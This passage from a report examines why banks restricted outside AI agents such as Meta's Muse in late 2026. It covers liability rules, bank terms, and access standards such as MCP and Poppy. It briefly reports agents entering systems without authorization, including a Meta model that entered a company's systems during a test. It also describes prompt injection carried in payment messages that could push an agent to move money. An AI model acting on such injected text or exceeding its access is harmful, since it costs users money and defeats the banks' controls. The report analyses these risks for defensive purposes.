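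In any of these disputes, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorized. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the customer's account in the meantime. But if the exception applies, the bank may only need to show that the customer gave Muse the password, which most customers would admit.

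### New terms at the banks

The banks' October announcements were mostly about keeping agents out. Over the next few weeks, several banks also changed their terms to specify who bears the losses if an agent gets in. JPMorgan updated its digital terms on 27 October. Two weeks earlier, Dimon had warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026). The new terms forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details. Colliander reports that customers who let an outside AI in anyway take on all risks and losses, including those from actions they didn't intend.

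Citi followed in mid-November. According to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), the bank treats everything a third-party agent does as the customer's own act. The customer is also responsible if the agent leaks the login details or is hacked, which is the third variant above. PNC changed its terms the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

Wells Fargo made no clear public statement about agents in October, but its new terms took effect on 24 November. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank accepts that customers may use third-party AI tools but reserves the right to restrict or block some of them. It says requests through a tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Under the firmer wording of the agreement itself, the bank deems an agent's instructions "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted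 in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, Faisal 2026). Customers use an agent at their own risk, and the bank has no duty to check what they allowed it to do.

The agreement already applied much of this to human helpers. The May 2026 version, which had no section on AI agents, made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorized, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. For an ordinary mistake like the misread bill, the new section mainly extends this rule to AI agents.

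The requirement to prove that an agent's access has ended is more unusual. Customers must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep evidence of this, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until the bank has been told. Colliander, citing American Banker, reports that Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to link liability to such proof. A spokesperson explained that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it.

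That is a fair reason to ask customers to tell the bank, but a weaker one to ask for proof, since a phone call is enough to end the exception under Regulation E. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could show that they had told an agent to stop, but it carried on. Under Regulation E, the answer depends mainly on whether the customer had also told the bank. If they had, they shouldn't owe anything for later transfers, even without a screenshot from Meta.

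### Can a contract reduce the customer's protection?

A bank can't use a contract to raise a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer above the limits in Regulation E. The CFPB's comment on liability states this explicitly, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act also bars agreements in which consumers waive their rights under it. Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms both state that they apply only as far as the law allows.

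Citi's clause on hacked tools would therefore probably be unenforceable in the third variant if the money came from an ordinary consumer account. In the second variant, the federal limit should still apply if a court finds that a criminal started the transfer without authority, even if the bank's terms deem every instruction from an agent to be authorized. The terms may be enforceable in the first variant, mostly because the customer had little protection to begin with.

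A customer who reads in a bank's terms that they use an agent at their own risk may never dispute a payment, even if the law is on their side. Wells Fargo's agreement also requires binding arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions, so many cases could end in private, without court rulings to settle how Regulation E applies to agents. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* nonetheless reports that financial services attorneys think litigation may be coming.

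### What Meta might owe

In its launch announcement, Meta didn't offer to repay bank transfers that Muse gets wrong, and its free coverage is only for shopping. A user who wants Meta to cover the missing $1,620 would probably have to rely on Muse's terms of use or on general law.

Those terms probably limit what Meta owes, as consumer software terms usually do. Meta's general terms for Facebook have for years capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid Meta in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. If the same cap applies to Muse, a user on the free plan could recover at most $100, and someone who had paid for the Maximum plan for three months could recover up to $300. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps, for example in cases of gross negligence, but challenging one would take a user a lot of money or time.

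Regulation E probably doesn't make Meta responsible in the bank's place. It can apply to a company that doesn't hold the customer's account, but generally only if the company issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. In these examples, Muse uses the customer's bank password, which Meta didn't issue. A regulator could take a different view if Meta later built its own way to send money from customers' accounts.

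### Cards, business accounts and brokerage accounts

Purchases through Link can fall under other rules, depending on the card used. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase, as panellists discussed in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A credit card customer in the US can often contest a charge for goods that never arrived, even if they authorized the purchase. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, mainly protects customers against transfers they didn't authorize.

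Regulation E protects consumers, so a small business that lets Muse use its business account can't rely on the $50 limit. Its protection would depend more on its agreement with the bank and on state commercial law.

Regulation E excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. If an agent buys 180 shares instead of 18, the customer has to rely on the brokerage agreement and securities law to recover any loss, and the price may have fallen before anyone notices. Robinhood, a US brokerage that lets customers trade through AI agents, makes users accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker. It limits how much they can lose by keeping the agent's money in a separate account and letting them set spending limits and switch the agent off.

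### The Canadian position

Canada has no close federal equivalent of Regulation E for online transfers. Federal law generally limits a customer's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, unless the customer was grossly negligent. Debit cards come under a voluntary industry code, the Canadian Code of Practice for Consumer Debit Card Services. It protects customers from losses they couldn't have prevented, but they can be liable if they voluntarily disclose their PIN. The code deals with cards and PINs, so it applies poorly to a password that Muse types into a bank's website.

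That leaves much more to the account agreement. Canadian banks generally require customers to keep their passwords secret, and usually promise to refund unauthorized transactions only if they do. A customer may therefore lose that protection simply by giving Muse a password.

In the third variant, a US customer who reported the theft promptly would owe $50, while a Canadian customer might have to bear all $1,800 if the bank enforced its agreement, even though the thief took the password from Meta. The bank could still decide to refund the money. If it refused, the customer could complain to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments, which can recommend compensation, or seek protection under provincial consumer law, which varies and can be more protective in Quebec.

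### Should customers bear the risk?

The case for making customers pay is strongest for ordinary mistakes, such as a misread bill. The customer chose the agent, gave it the password and gets the convenience. The bank can't see what the customer asked Muse to do and may have told the customer not to share the password. If banks had to refund every such mistake, they would pass the cost on to customers who never use an agent, and Meta would have less reason to make Muse more accurate.

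But customers can't inspect Muse's safeguards any better than a bank can, and they can't realistically negotiate terms with Meta or the bank. The banks' new terms also cover much more than ordinary mistakes. Citi's clause includes hacking, where the customer may have done nothing wrong beyond choosing the tool, and Colliander notes that the new terms don't apply to Citi's own AI agents. This gives some support to the view that banks are using agents as a chance to avoid losses they would otherwise have to cover. The clauses could also help banks keep low-interest deposits.

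A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered suggested a third answer, that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes good sense for the misread bill, because Meta can test Muse on thousands of bills and change how it asks for approval, while the customer can only check one payment at a time. It would be harder to apply when the customer's request was vague, and Meta would presumably charge for the risk or stop Muse from making such payments.

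PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. The state can't rewrite Regulation E, but the federal Act lets states give consumers more protection than it does.

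## Why Muse was the agent that was named

The October restrictions and the banks' new terms on losses apply to outside agents from any company. Muse became the usual example partly because RBC's chief executive reportedly talked about it, but mostly because journalists used it to explain what the banks meant. Of the ten institutions the press linked to restrictions, only RBC and Schwab appear to have named Muse, and in both cases the evidence is a paraphrase.

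### Did the banks name Muse?

Jamie Dimon doesn't appear to have named Muse when he announced JPMorgan's refusal on 13 October. 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call, includes the exchange, and no speaker in it mentions Muse. Ebrahim Poonawala, a Bank of America analyst, asked how JPMorgan saw the risk of disruption from AI agents, and whether "rogue agents" made it harder for banks to use their own agents. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, answered first and mentioned several personal agents that companies had launched that quarter. Dimon then warned about rogue agents and refused entry to "just any outside agent".

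Muse came out in the quarter Barnum was describing, so he very likely had it in mind, along with other agents. Poonawala used the phrase "rogue agents" in a question about agents inside a bank, and Dimon applied it to the danger for customers. Two days later, Fortune put both the phrase and Muse in the headline of Hong's article.

Something similar happened in Canada. At 2:55 p.m. on 28 October, BNN Bloomberg published the Canadian Press story with RBC's and BMO's statements, which doesn't mention Muse. At 3:59 p.m., Global News summarised the bans as covering agents "like Meta's Muse". The next morning, Lagerquist also used Muse as the example and called it popular.

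RBC is the main exception. Its chief executive, Dave McKay, reportedly said on television that the bank was considering blocking Muse. Within the next week, Chouiekh interviewed Bruce Ross, who leads RBC's AI work, and reported that RBC wouldn't admit "the likes of Meta's Muse" without sufficient safeguards. 凤凰网 also lists Muse among the agents covered by the staff memo, which came a week after McKay's remarks. Chouiekh's article doesn't report that RBC had found Muse in any customer's account. RBC's executives may simply have named the agent people had heard of, as the journalists did.

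Schwab had more direct experience, since it had blocked an agent that second-hand reports identify as Muse.

### Meta's reach

Few bank customers had heard of a personal AI agent before September, so a reporter needed an example, and Muse was easy to recognise. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that Muse had more than 730,000 downloads within five days, ahead of ChatGPT and Claude, and that by 18 September it had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app on Apple's App Store. Meta's shares rose more than 11% on 21 September, which made Muse a business story three weeks before any bank commented on agents.

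Muse's free plan mattered too, because anyone in the US with a phone could try the agent in an afternoon. An agent that costs $100 a month, or that users must install from a command line, is a problem for a bank's security team but affects few of its customers.

Muse's reach is a better explanation for why it was named than for why banks restricted agents. Despite Muse's millions of accounts, Schwab was catching few agents, and RBC expected its block to disappoint few clients. The number of agents trying to log in gave banks little reason to act, so they more likely acted because millions of people might soon try using one.

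### A money feature next to stored passwords

Muse was also an obvious example because Meta and Plaid had advertised it for personal finance. Hong calls its financial capabilities a focal point of the launch. A general-purpose agent might also be able to open a bank's website, but Meta was inviting people to connect their accounts to Muse and discuss their spending with it.

However, the advertised feature used Plaid, while JPMorgan objected to agents that log in with the customer's password. Muse offered both routes, and a customer might not notice the difference. Someone who had connected a checking account through Plaid could easily type the bank password into Muse's browser after finding that the Plaid connection couldn't pay a bill.

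It is unclear how many people did this. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) cites survey data in which 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment credentials. If that share applied to 10 million Muse users, 3.5 million people would have done so. The actual number could be lower, because people don't always do what they say they would in a survey, and a bank password is more sensitive than a saved card. It could also be higher, because people who sign up for an agent are probably more willing than average to give it access.

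### Amazon's block on 20 September

Amazon objected to Muse before any of these banks did so publicly. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant entirely, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Meta declined, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). On Sunday 20 September, twelve days after the US launch, Muse users began to see a pop-up on Amazon saying that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", as quoted in The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026).

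Amazon had several complaints. Meta hadn't told it that Muse would use the store. Muse also didn't identify itself, although Amazon's terms require an agent to include a line of text in its requests that shows what it is. And if a user asked, Muse could open account pages and past orders. Deutscher writes that Amazon saw this as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts", a complaint that a bank could also have made.

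Amazon's most serious accusation was that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had in effect answered this at launch, when it described how Muse stores passwords. Both companies' statements can be true, although TechSpot finds a partial contradiction between them. Meta's system keeps the password, which worries Amazon, but the model can't read it, as Meta promised. The companies disagree about whether a customer may give Meta a password at all. Meta has since taken a step toward addressing Amazon's other complaint, about identification. It told Hong in October that it was developing a standard, called Poppy, to make clear to companies when an agent is acting for a customer.

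Amazon also had advertising income at stake. It earned $68 billion from ads in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product doesn't look at sponsored listings. Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, and in 2025 it had sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a shopping agent. An appeals court dismissed the Perplexity case in August 2026 but left Amazon free to block agents that break its terms.

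None of the banks' published statements mentions Amazon. Amazon's decision to block Muse probably influenced the coverage more than it influenced the banks, since it had already made Muse known as an agent that stored passwords and that a large company had rejected. PYMNTS mentioned the Amazon dispute the day after Dimon spoke.

### Meta's record on privacy

Meta's history gives people reasons to be wary of giving it financial data. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle US charges that it had deceived users about their control over personal information. Banks had a more specific reason to be wary, because The Wall Street Journal had reported in August 2018 that Facebook asked large US banks, including JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Citi, to share customers' card transactions and account balances for new services in Messenger. One bank reportedly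 left the talks over privacy. Muse lets Meta receive much of the same data if the customer agrees.

Meta's record is a plausible reason for executives to think of the company first, but there is little direct evidence for this. No bank cited that record in the October statements. JPMorgan, Citi and RBC wrote rules for third-party agents in general, whereas a bank that mainly distrusted Meta could have blocked Muse and admitted agents from companies it trusted more.

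The leak of private Muse conversations through a sharing feature came too late to explain the first announcements. News that Meta had suspended the feature broke on 20 October, a week after Dimon's remarks. RBC made its decision a week after that news, so the leak could have influenced its security review, but the memo's reported reasons don't include it.

### The incidents behind "rogue agents"

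By October, "rogue agent" usually meant software that had accessed systems its makers hadn't intended it to. Hong connects JPMorgan's concern to incidents in which such agents accessed a public Medicare statistics service without authorization. The earlier Fortune story that Hong links to is about OpenAI's agents, and none of the incidents involved Muse.

Hong also describes a criminal campaign reported in a September research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Three open-source agents allegedly worked together to break into at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Those agents were apparently doing what criminals wanted, which is a very different problem from a customer's own agent paying the wrong electricity company, so blocking Muse at the login page would not stop the criminals.

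CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported in August 2026 that, before Muse came out, a Meta model had entered a real company's systems during a test. Meta confirmed the incident. This is the closest link between Meta and the fear of rogue agents, but it did not involve an agent running errands for a customer, and neither Hong's article nor the banks' quoted statements mention it.

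These incidents help explain why Dimon's phrase spread so quickly, but not why people attached it to Muse, since the best-known cases involved other companies' agents.

### Deposits, and who the customer talks to

A less flattering explanation, offered by critics, is that banks feared Muse as a competitor. Customers leave large sums in accounts that pay almost no interest because moving the money is a chore, and an agent could easily do it for them. Some US banks had themselves raised this concern with regulators.

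JPMorgan discussed the competition openly on the call at which Dimon refused outside agents. Barnum said that bank shares had reacted a little to the quarter's new personal agents, 金融界 reports. He described the threat as a mix of two old ones, customers moving their money for higher interest and financial technology companies with better apps. JPMorgan's strategy was to remain the customer's main bank instead of competing for all the money that customers might move for a better rate. Barnum also mentioned Smart Cash, a product that JPMorgan had begun testing with selected customers in the previous few weeks. He didn't describe how it worked, but the name suggests that it has something to do with idle cash.

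Being a customer's main bank is worth more than the deposits. A customer who opens the Chase app to check a balance may see an offer for a credit card or a mortgage. If the customer asks Muse instead, they see whatever Muse shows, and they could also ask it which bank has the cheapest mortgage. The bank would still hold the money and carry the risk of fraud, but Meta would have the customer's attention. Bishop describes the Amazon dispute similarly, as part of an industry fight over who controls the customer relationship.

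JPMorgan had also wanted more control over outside access before Muse existed. During its 2025 dispute with Plaid, it found that only 13% of the data requests to its systems came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS. The dispute ended with an agreement under which JPMorgan is paid for access, so the bank had a reason to dislike an agent that used a password to collect the same data for free.

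The banks answer that security and liability are reason enough for the restrictions. Dimon said outside agents were too risky for clients as well as for JPMorgan. Ross told Chouiekh that RBC needed to be able to prevent unauthorized activity by agents and establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Even a bank with no low-interest deposits to protect would face these problems.

The access that the banks left open suggests that keeping deposits was not their main aim. JPMorgan and Citi continued to allow the data connections that an agent needs to spot idle cash, and cutting those off would have been a better first step toward keeping deposits. Blocking logins is also an unreliable way to keep them, because a US customer can open a savings account elsewhere and have the new bank pull the money across without Muse logging in to the old one.

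A rule against transfers by agents makes it a little harder for customers to leave a bank, and the banks knew this. Security and liability are enough to explain the restrictions, but the desire to keep customers probably made them easier to adopt. The banks' motives would be clearer if agents could make payments through a connection the bank considered safe. If a bank then let agents pay an electricity bill but not move savings to a competitor, the restriction would be hard to justify on security grounds.

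### Did Muse's launch cause the restrictions?

The timing is consistent with Muse having prompted the banks' actions. JPMorgan spoke five weeks after Muse's US launch, and RBC told staff about its block less than six weeks after Muse reached Canada. But the same period included the rogue-agent incidents and the launch of other personal agents, so the dates alone don't show that Muse was the cause.

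Banks were worried about outside access before the October 2026 restrictions. A year earlier, JPMorgan had fought with Plaid over other companies' access to customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase's *line of business ceo letters to shareholders 2025* also acknowledged that security must "evolve, and scale" alongside AI agents. The letters are weak evidence of a plan to block anyone, and weaker than the Plaid dispute, because the passage is mostly about how the bank protects data as it adopts AI itself.

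Many Canadian budgeting apps still log in with customers' passwords, which breaks the terms of some big banks. Chouiekh writes that the banks had generally been reluctant to block those apps outright because so many customers rely on them. Banks had tolerated password sharing for years, so it can't alone explain why several of them acted against personal agents within weeks. Unlike the apps, agents might move money, and they were new enough that a block would upset few people. Blocking them would have been much harder once millions of customers depended on them. Muse was the popular agent, so banks had a reason to act soon after it arrived.

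MobileSyrup offers US banks' reports of unauthorized activity as another trigger for the Canadian blocks. Those reports may have sped up RBC's decision, but they can't have started the discussion. Although the Canadian banks announced their blocks after the reports, McKay was reportedly considering a block on Muse before Axios published them on 22 October.

The strongest argument that Muse was not the only cause of the rules is that they cover outside agents from any company. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules across countries, had also urged institutions to verify the identities of AI agents in general and restrict their access to sensitive information. Without Muse, banks would probably have written similar rules once some other agent became popular.

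Muse most likely affected the timing of the restrictions, and the evidence for this is much stronger at RBC than at the other banks. RBC's chief executive reportedly spoke about blocking Muse specifically, and within about a week the bank had a rule for all third-party personal agents. At JPMorgan, Muse was probably one of several launches that made an existing policy more urgent. By 15 October, Schwab was keeping track of the agents it blocked, but it hasn't disclosed when the blocks began. If it was already blocking agents in August, Muse can't have been the reason it started. At Citi, BMO, CIBC and TD, the only public links between the decision and Muse are the date and reporters' use of Muse as the example.

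## Forms of access that banks accept

The banks that refused Muse's logins in October 2026 still allowed some forms of AI access. JPMorgan and Citi left open a way to access customers' data, Schwab runs its own connection for outside AI models, and at least one fintech company lets agents request payments. In these arrangements, unlike with a password login, the institution knows that a program is making the request and uses its own computers to enforce the limits.

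### Read-only data through an aggregator

Muse's Finances feature already gets its data this way, through Plaid. A read-only connection doesn't let the agent send money, but the agent can still do harm with what it reads, for instance by leaking a year of transactions to another website. The data could also contain a prompt injection, because some payments carry a message from the sender. A stranger could send a user $1 with a message containing instructions for the user's agent. The agent couldn't move money through Plaid in response, but it might do so through some other form of access the user had given it.

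JPMorgan supports this kind of access, but no longer for free. In mid-2025 it told data aggregators that it would start charging for customer data. The bank argued that it bore the cost of supplying data that other companies built their businesses on. Fintech companies replied that the data belonged to the customers and that high fees could put small apps out of business. JPMorgan also complained about the volume of requests, only 13% of which came from customers making transactions. JPMorgan and Plaid ended their dispute in September 2025 with a paid data access agreement, but didn't publish the price.

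The 13% figure is a narrow measure of waste, because a budgeting app that updates balances overnight makes requests that no transaction prompted, even though the customer signed up for those updates. Agents could strengthen the argument that many requests are wasteful. An agent that checks a balance every hour makes about 720 requests a month, while a customer who opens a budgeting app every other day triggers about 15. If a bank charges by the request, the maker of a free agent would have to pay for the requests itself or have the agent check less often. Yelp has gone further than JPMorgan did and opens its service only to agent providers that pay, according to 金融界.

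### Connections that the institution runs itself

A financial company can also connect directly with the AI model. Schwab does this with a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models call functions on other companies' systems. An MCP server gives the model a list of functions with a description of each. The model picks one, such as a balance check, and sends a request. The server checks that the customer has allowed the request and returns the answer as data.

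金融界 reports that outside models can get account balances and research from Schwab's server but can't transfer money. This kind of limit is more reliable than one inside the agent, because a model can't call a transfer function the server doesn't have, even when it misunderstands the client or follows instructions from a malicious web page.

Equals Money, a payments fintech, set the same limit in September, before the big US banks made their statements. Its customers can retrieve data through an MCP server but can't start a payment, according to *Equals Money limits MCP server access to data, not payments* (Faye, 2026). Equals Money presumably doesn't have a large pool of low-interest deposits to protect, so its choice lends some support to the banks' claim that payments by agents are risky.

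Each connection covers only one institution, which is a drawback for customers. Someone with accounts at four banks would need four connections and would have to wait for each bank to build its own, whereas Plaid already connects to thousands of institutions.

### Accounts and cards made for agents

Robinhood, which launched agentic trading and an agentic credit card in May 2026, restrains agents with separate accounts, spending limits and an off switch. It can enforce these controls without judging what an agent is trying to do. If a customer moves $500 into the agent's account and the agent buys the wrong shares, the customer could lose the $500, but the agent cannot reach their other savings.

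Mercury, which provides accounts to start-ups, applied a similar idea to company spending in August. Its Agent Cards let an AI agent pay with its own card instead of a person's, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). A separate card should make the agent's purchases easy to identify on a statement, and the company can presumably cancel it without affecting employees' cards.

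Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told an American Banker conference that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money. Ward expected consumer agents to need the same kind of permissions, with limits set by the bank. However, most households lack the finance staff that companies have to check those payments.

Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Users can analyze their portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades by typing requests, Hong reports. The assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Users have to approve each trade, though a mistaken one could still lose money.

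A customer's approval is more useful to a bank when given in the bank's own app. The bank then has evidence that the customer agreed to that exact trade or payment, which it would not get from an approval in Meta's app.

Some smaller American banks are giving agents access to accounts while JPMorgan restricts it, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. The choice of bank may therefore matter a great deal to someone who wants Muse to manage their money.

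### How Poppy works

Poppy, short for Personal Agent Protocol, is meant to replace one-off arrangements with a common standard. Meta is developing it with Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service. The protocol's website calls the present situation "all or nothing", because a company either blocks an agent or lets it do anything the customer can. With Poppy, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and require the guest's approval for a booking.

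None of the big banks in the October coverage appears to use Poppy, but suppose one did, and the user who was $40 short for the electricity bill asked Muse to move the money from savings. The process would run roughly like this:

1. Muse reads a file named poppy.json at a fixed address on the bank's website. The file identifies the bank and lists the permissions that an agent can request.
2. Muse starts a session and identifies itself with a cryptographic signature. It signs with a private key, and the bank checks the signature against the matching public key. Another program couldn't pose as Muse without stealing the private key.
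3. The user logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what to allow. They might let Muse see balances and move money between their own accounts, but not pay anyone else.
4. The bank issues an access token that covers only those permissions.
5. Muse requests the $40 transfer. The bank checks the token, then makes the transfer or asks the user to confirm it first.
6. The user or the bank can later revoke Muse's access without changing the password.

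*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for an early draft in which the agent must supply a fresh proof of its identity with every request, so a thief who copied the token would have trouble using it. Charles works at Datalayer, which makes the software.

Much of this resembles a Plaid connection, but the agent connects under its own name and can request permission to make changes as well as read data. The session also carries over to the company's website. The agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, so a bank could apply the customer's choices page by page and refuse a transfer from an agent allowed only to view balances.

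The permissions have become more specific since the first draft. In October, customers could choose only between read-only and write access, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) by the independent tracker poppy.md. 박's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reproduces an example from version 1.0 that has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and using saved addresses, and marks order changes as irreversible. A bank could presumably write a similar list that separates transfers between the customer's own accounts from payments to other people.

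Poppy also lets a company accept the customer's email and password from the agent. That option would bring back the credential sharing that JPMorgan refuses, but a bank could leave it off.

### Who has joined Poppy

Meta and Sierra announced Poppy on 6 October, a week before JPMorgan's refusal, with partners including Shopify, Stripe, Walmart, Instinct and the mortgage company Rocket. They published a draft on 9 October. Version 1.0 followed on 13 November, when Sierra switched Poppy on for all Muse users and Shopify merchants, according to *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page of posts by its co-founder. By then Poppy had more than 100 design partners, and Muse checked for a Poppy file first on every site it visited.

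The speed has caused compatibility problems. *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) counts four drafts of the protocol in a month. On 17 November, 박 checked the Poppy files of three Shopify shops and Mercury and found that all four still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use them. Such mismatches are common in young standards and easy enough to fix, but a bank would want more stability before it let money move this way.

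Mercury is the most relevant partner because its connection is live and goes beyond reading data. Customers with business or personal accounts can have an agent check balances, review transactions and request payments or transfers. Mercury says it sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval policy. This access is close to what the large banks refused in October. But PYMNTS's *Mercury Integrates AI-Powered Payroll Capabilities Into Entrepreneur Accounts* (2026) calls Mercury a fintech company, and an approval policy is better suited to a business where a second employee can check a payment than to someone who banks alone.

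Synchrony, a large US card issuer that owns a bank, is also a partner. Sierra's announcement presents it as one of the live examples, but 박 points out that the text only describes Synchrony as exploring how agents could help people find products they can afford and financing to pay for them. So a banking group has joined, but it doesn't appear to have opened customers' accounts to agents. None of the ten institutions that the press linked to the October restrictions appears to have announced by early December that it was joining.

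A cautious bank also has a reason to wait, because it isn't yet clear which agent protocols will last. Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026) reports that Stripe and Shopify already support a rival protocol from Visa. Visa's protocol and Poppy may be complementary, since Visa's proves which agent is visiting and Poppy also deals with what the customer has allowed. But Decagon released a competing standard for customer consent on the same day as Poppy. In *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), poppy.md expects some of the many agent protocols to merge or fade.

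### Which of the banks' objections would Poppy answer?

At the same American Banker conference, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, said a bank needs to confirm that an agent is acting for the right human, that it is the right agent, that it has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did.

Poppy would help a great deal with the first three. The customer proves their identity on the bank's page, the signature identifies the agent, and the token records the permission. Muse would no longer need the customer's password, and the bank could tell Muse from a customer without studying keystrokes. Banks would still need to detect agents that don't identify themselves, because a criminal using an agent with a stolen password has no reason to disclose it.

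The customer's intention is harder to confirm. The signature and the token would both be valid even if Muse misread a $180 bill and paid $1,800, or if a prompt injection caused the payment. An extension that Charles describes would partly solve this. The company proposes an action and the customer approves that exact version, so a change in the amount should need a new approval. However, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still on Poppy's roadmap in November. Until they are available, a bank would have to ask the customer directly.

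Poppy also doesn't settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, made the same point about the original announcement, noting that a protocol can control which agents get access without resolving liability. Schwab and Bank of America both cited unsettled liability as a reason for their restrictions, so either could adopt Poppy and still refuse payments by agents. Bank of America is working on liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS, and those rules may matter more for payments than the protocol does.

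A standard that lets agents move savings safely would probably make the banks' commercial worry worse. Neely warns that a business could lose its direct relationship with customers if agents compare offers for them, and the standard would make it easier to act on those comparisons.

### May US banks lawfully refuse agents?

US banks can probably refuse an agent that logs in with a customer's password, and no federal law clearly requires them to let an agent make payments. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, comes closest to creating a right of access. It requires financial companies to give consumers electronic information about their own accounts, under CFPB rules.

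The act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress was writing about people and organizations with legal authority to act for someone else, so Meta would have a better claim to that role than Muse. Even if Meta qualified, section 1033 would give it a right to information but not to the bank's payment pages.

The CFPB's 2024 rule under section 1033 would have helped agents more, but only to get data. It required banks to give authorized companies a suitable connection to customers' data, free of charge. Companies couldn't use customers' login details on that connection, so the rule pushed the industry away from credential sharing, as the banks did in October 2026. Banks could refuse access for legitimate security reasons. The data included the account details needed to start a payment through the ordinary payment network,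 but the rule didn't require banks to carry out an agent's instruction to pay a bill or move savings.

Banks sued as soon as the CFPB issued the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky blocked its enforcement while the agency reconsidered it. By 5 August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). A few days later, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on fees. Lifting it would give deals like JPMorgan's with Plaid a firmer legal footing.

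In *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026), experts predict another lawsuit, from either banks or fintech companies depending on how the proposal deals with fees. A proposal has to go through public comment before it becomes a final rule, so a replacement was probably not in force by early December 2026. For now, a customer's access through Plaid depends mostly on agreements between companies.

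### Canada's consumer-driven banking law

Canada's Parliament passed its first Consumer-Driven Banking Act in June 2024. "Consumer-driven banking" is the government's term for open banking. Under the plan, accredited companies would receive a customer's data through secure connections, so apps would no longer need to collect passwords. In its November 2025 budget, the government proposed replacing the act and moving supervision from the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada to the Bank of Canada.

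The budget put data sharing first and aimed to add payments by mid-2027. On that timetable, the framework did not yet give Canadian customers in December 2026 the right to have an outside company start a payment from their account. RBC could therefore block Muse's logins without breaking a duty to accept payments started by Muse.

The law may eventually make it harder for banks to refuse all requests from AI agents. If Meta, or a company working with it, gained accreditation, a participating bank could not refuse a customer's request just because it came through an AI agent. This protection would cover only requests made through the approved connection, not Muse's use of a password in a browser.

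Banks in the EU and the UK are already legally required to let licensed companies start payments from a customer's online account with the customer's consent, usually after the customer completes a security check. An AI agent doesn't gain this right just because a customer gave it a password.

### The case against the blocks, and the banks' reply

The arguments against the blocks come largely from the older dispute over bank data. The Financial Technology Association, a US trade group, joined the court case to defend the CFPB's 2024 rule, and Consumer Reports also supported it. Neither position was about Muse, and someone who wants consumers to control their bank data may still not want agents to pay consumers' bills.

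Critics of the restrictions argue that the account belongs to the customer, who should be free to choose who helps with it. A bank that can refuse every outside helper, or charge whatever it likes for access, can shut out competitors while it builds its own product. Critics can point to JPMorgan, which refused outside agents while testing Smart Cash. PYMNTS describes Smart Cash as a cash sweep, a service that moves idle money automatically. The customers who would gain most from an agent may be those with the least time to compare savings rates or cancel a forgotten subscription.

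Blocking agents can reduce safety. If a bank offers no approved way for an agent to pay a bill, some customers will keep having agents try to log in with their passwords, and the agents that get through will be those the bank fails to recognise.

The banks reply that a customer's consent doesn't make an agent safe, citing the security and liability concerns they raised in October. JPMorgan and Citi can also point to the data connections they left open, which let customers get advice from an agent without giving it control of their money.

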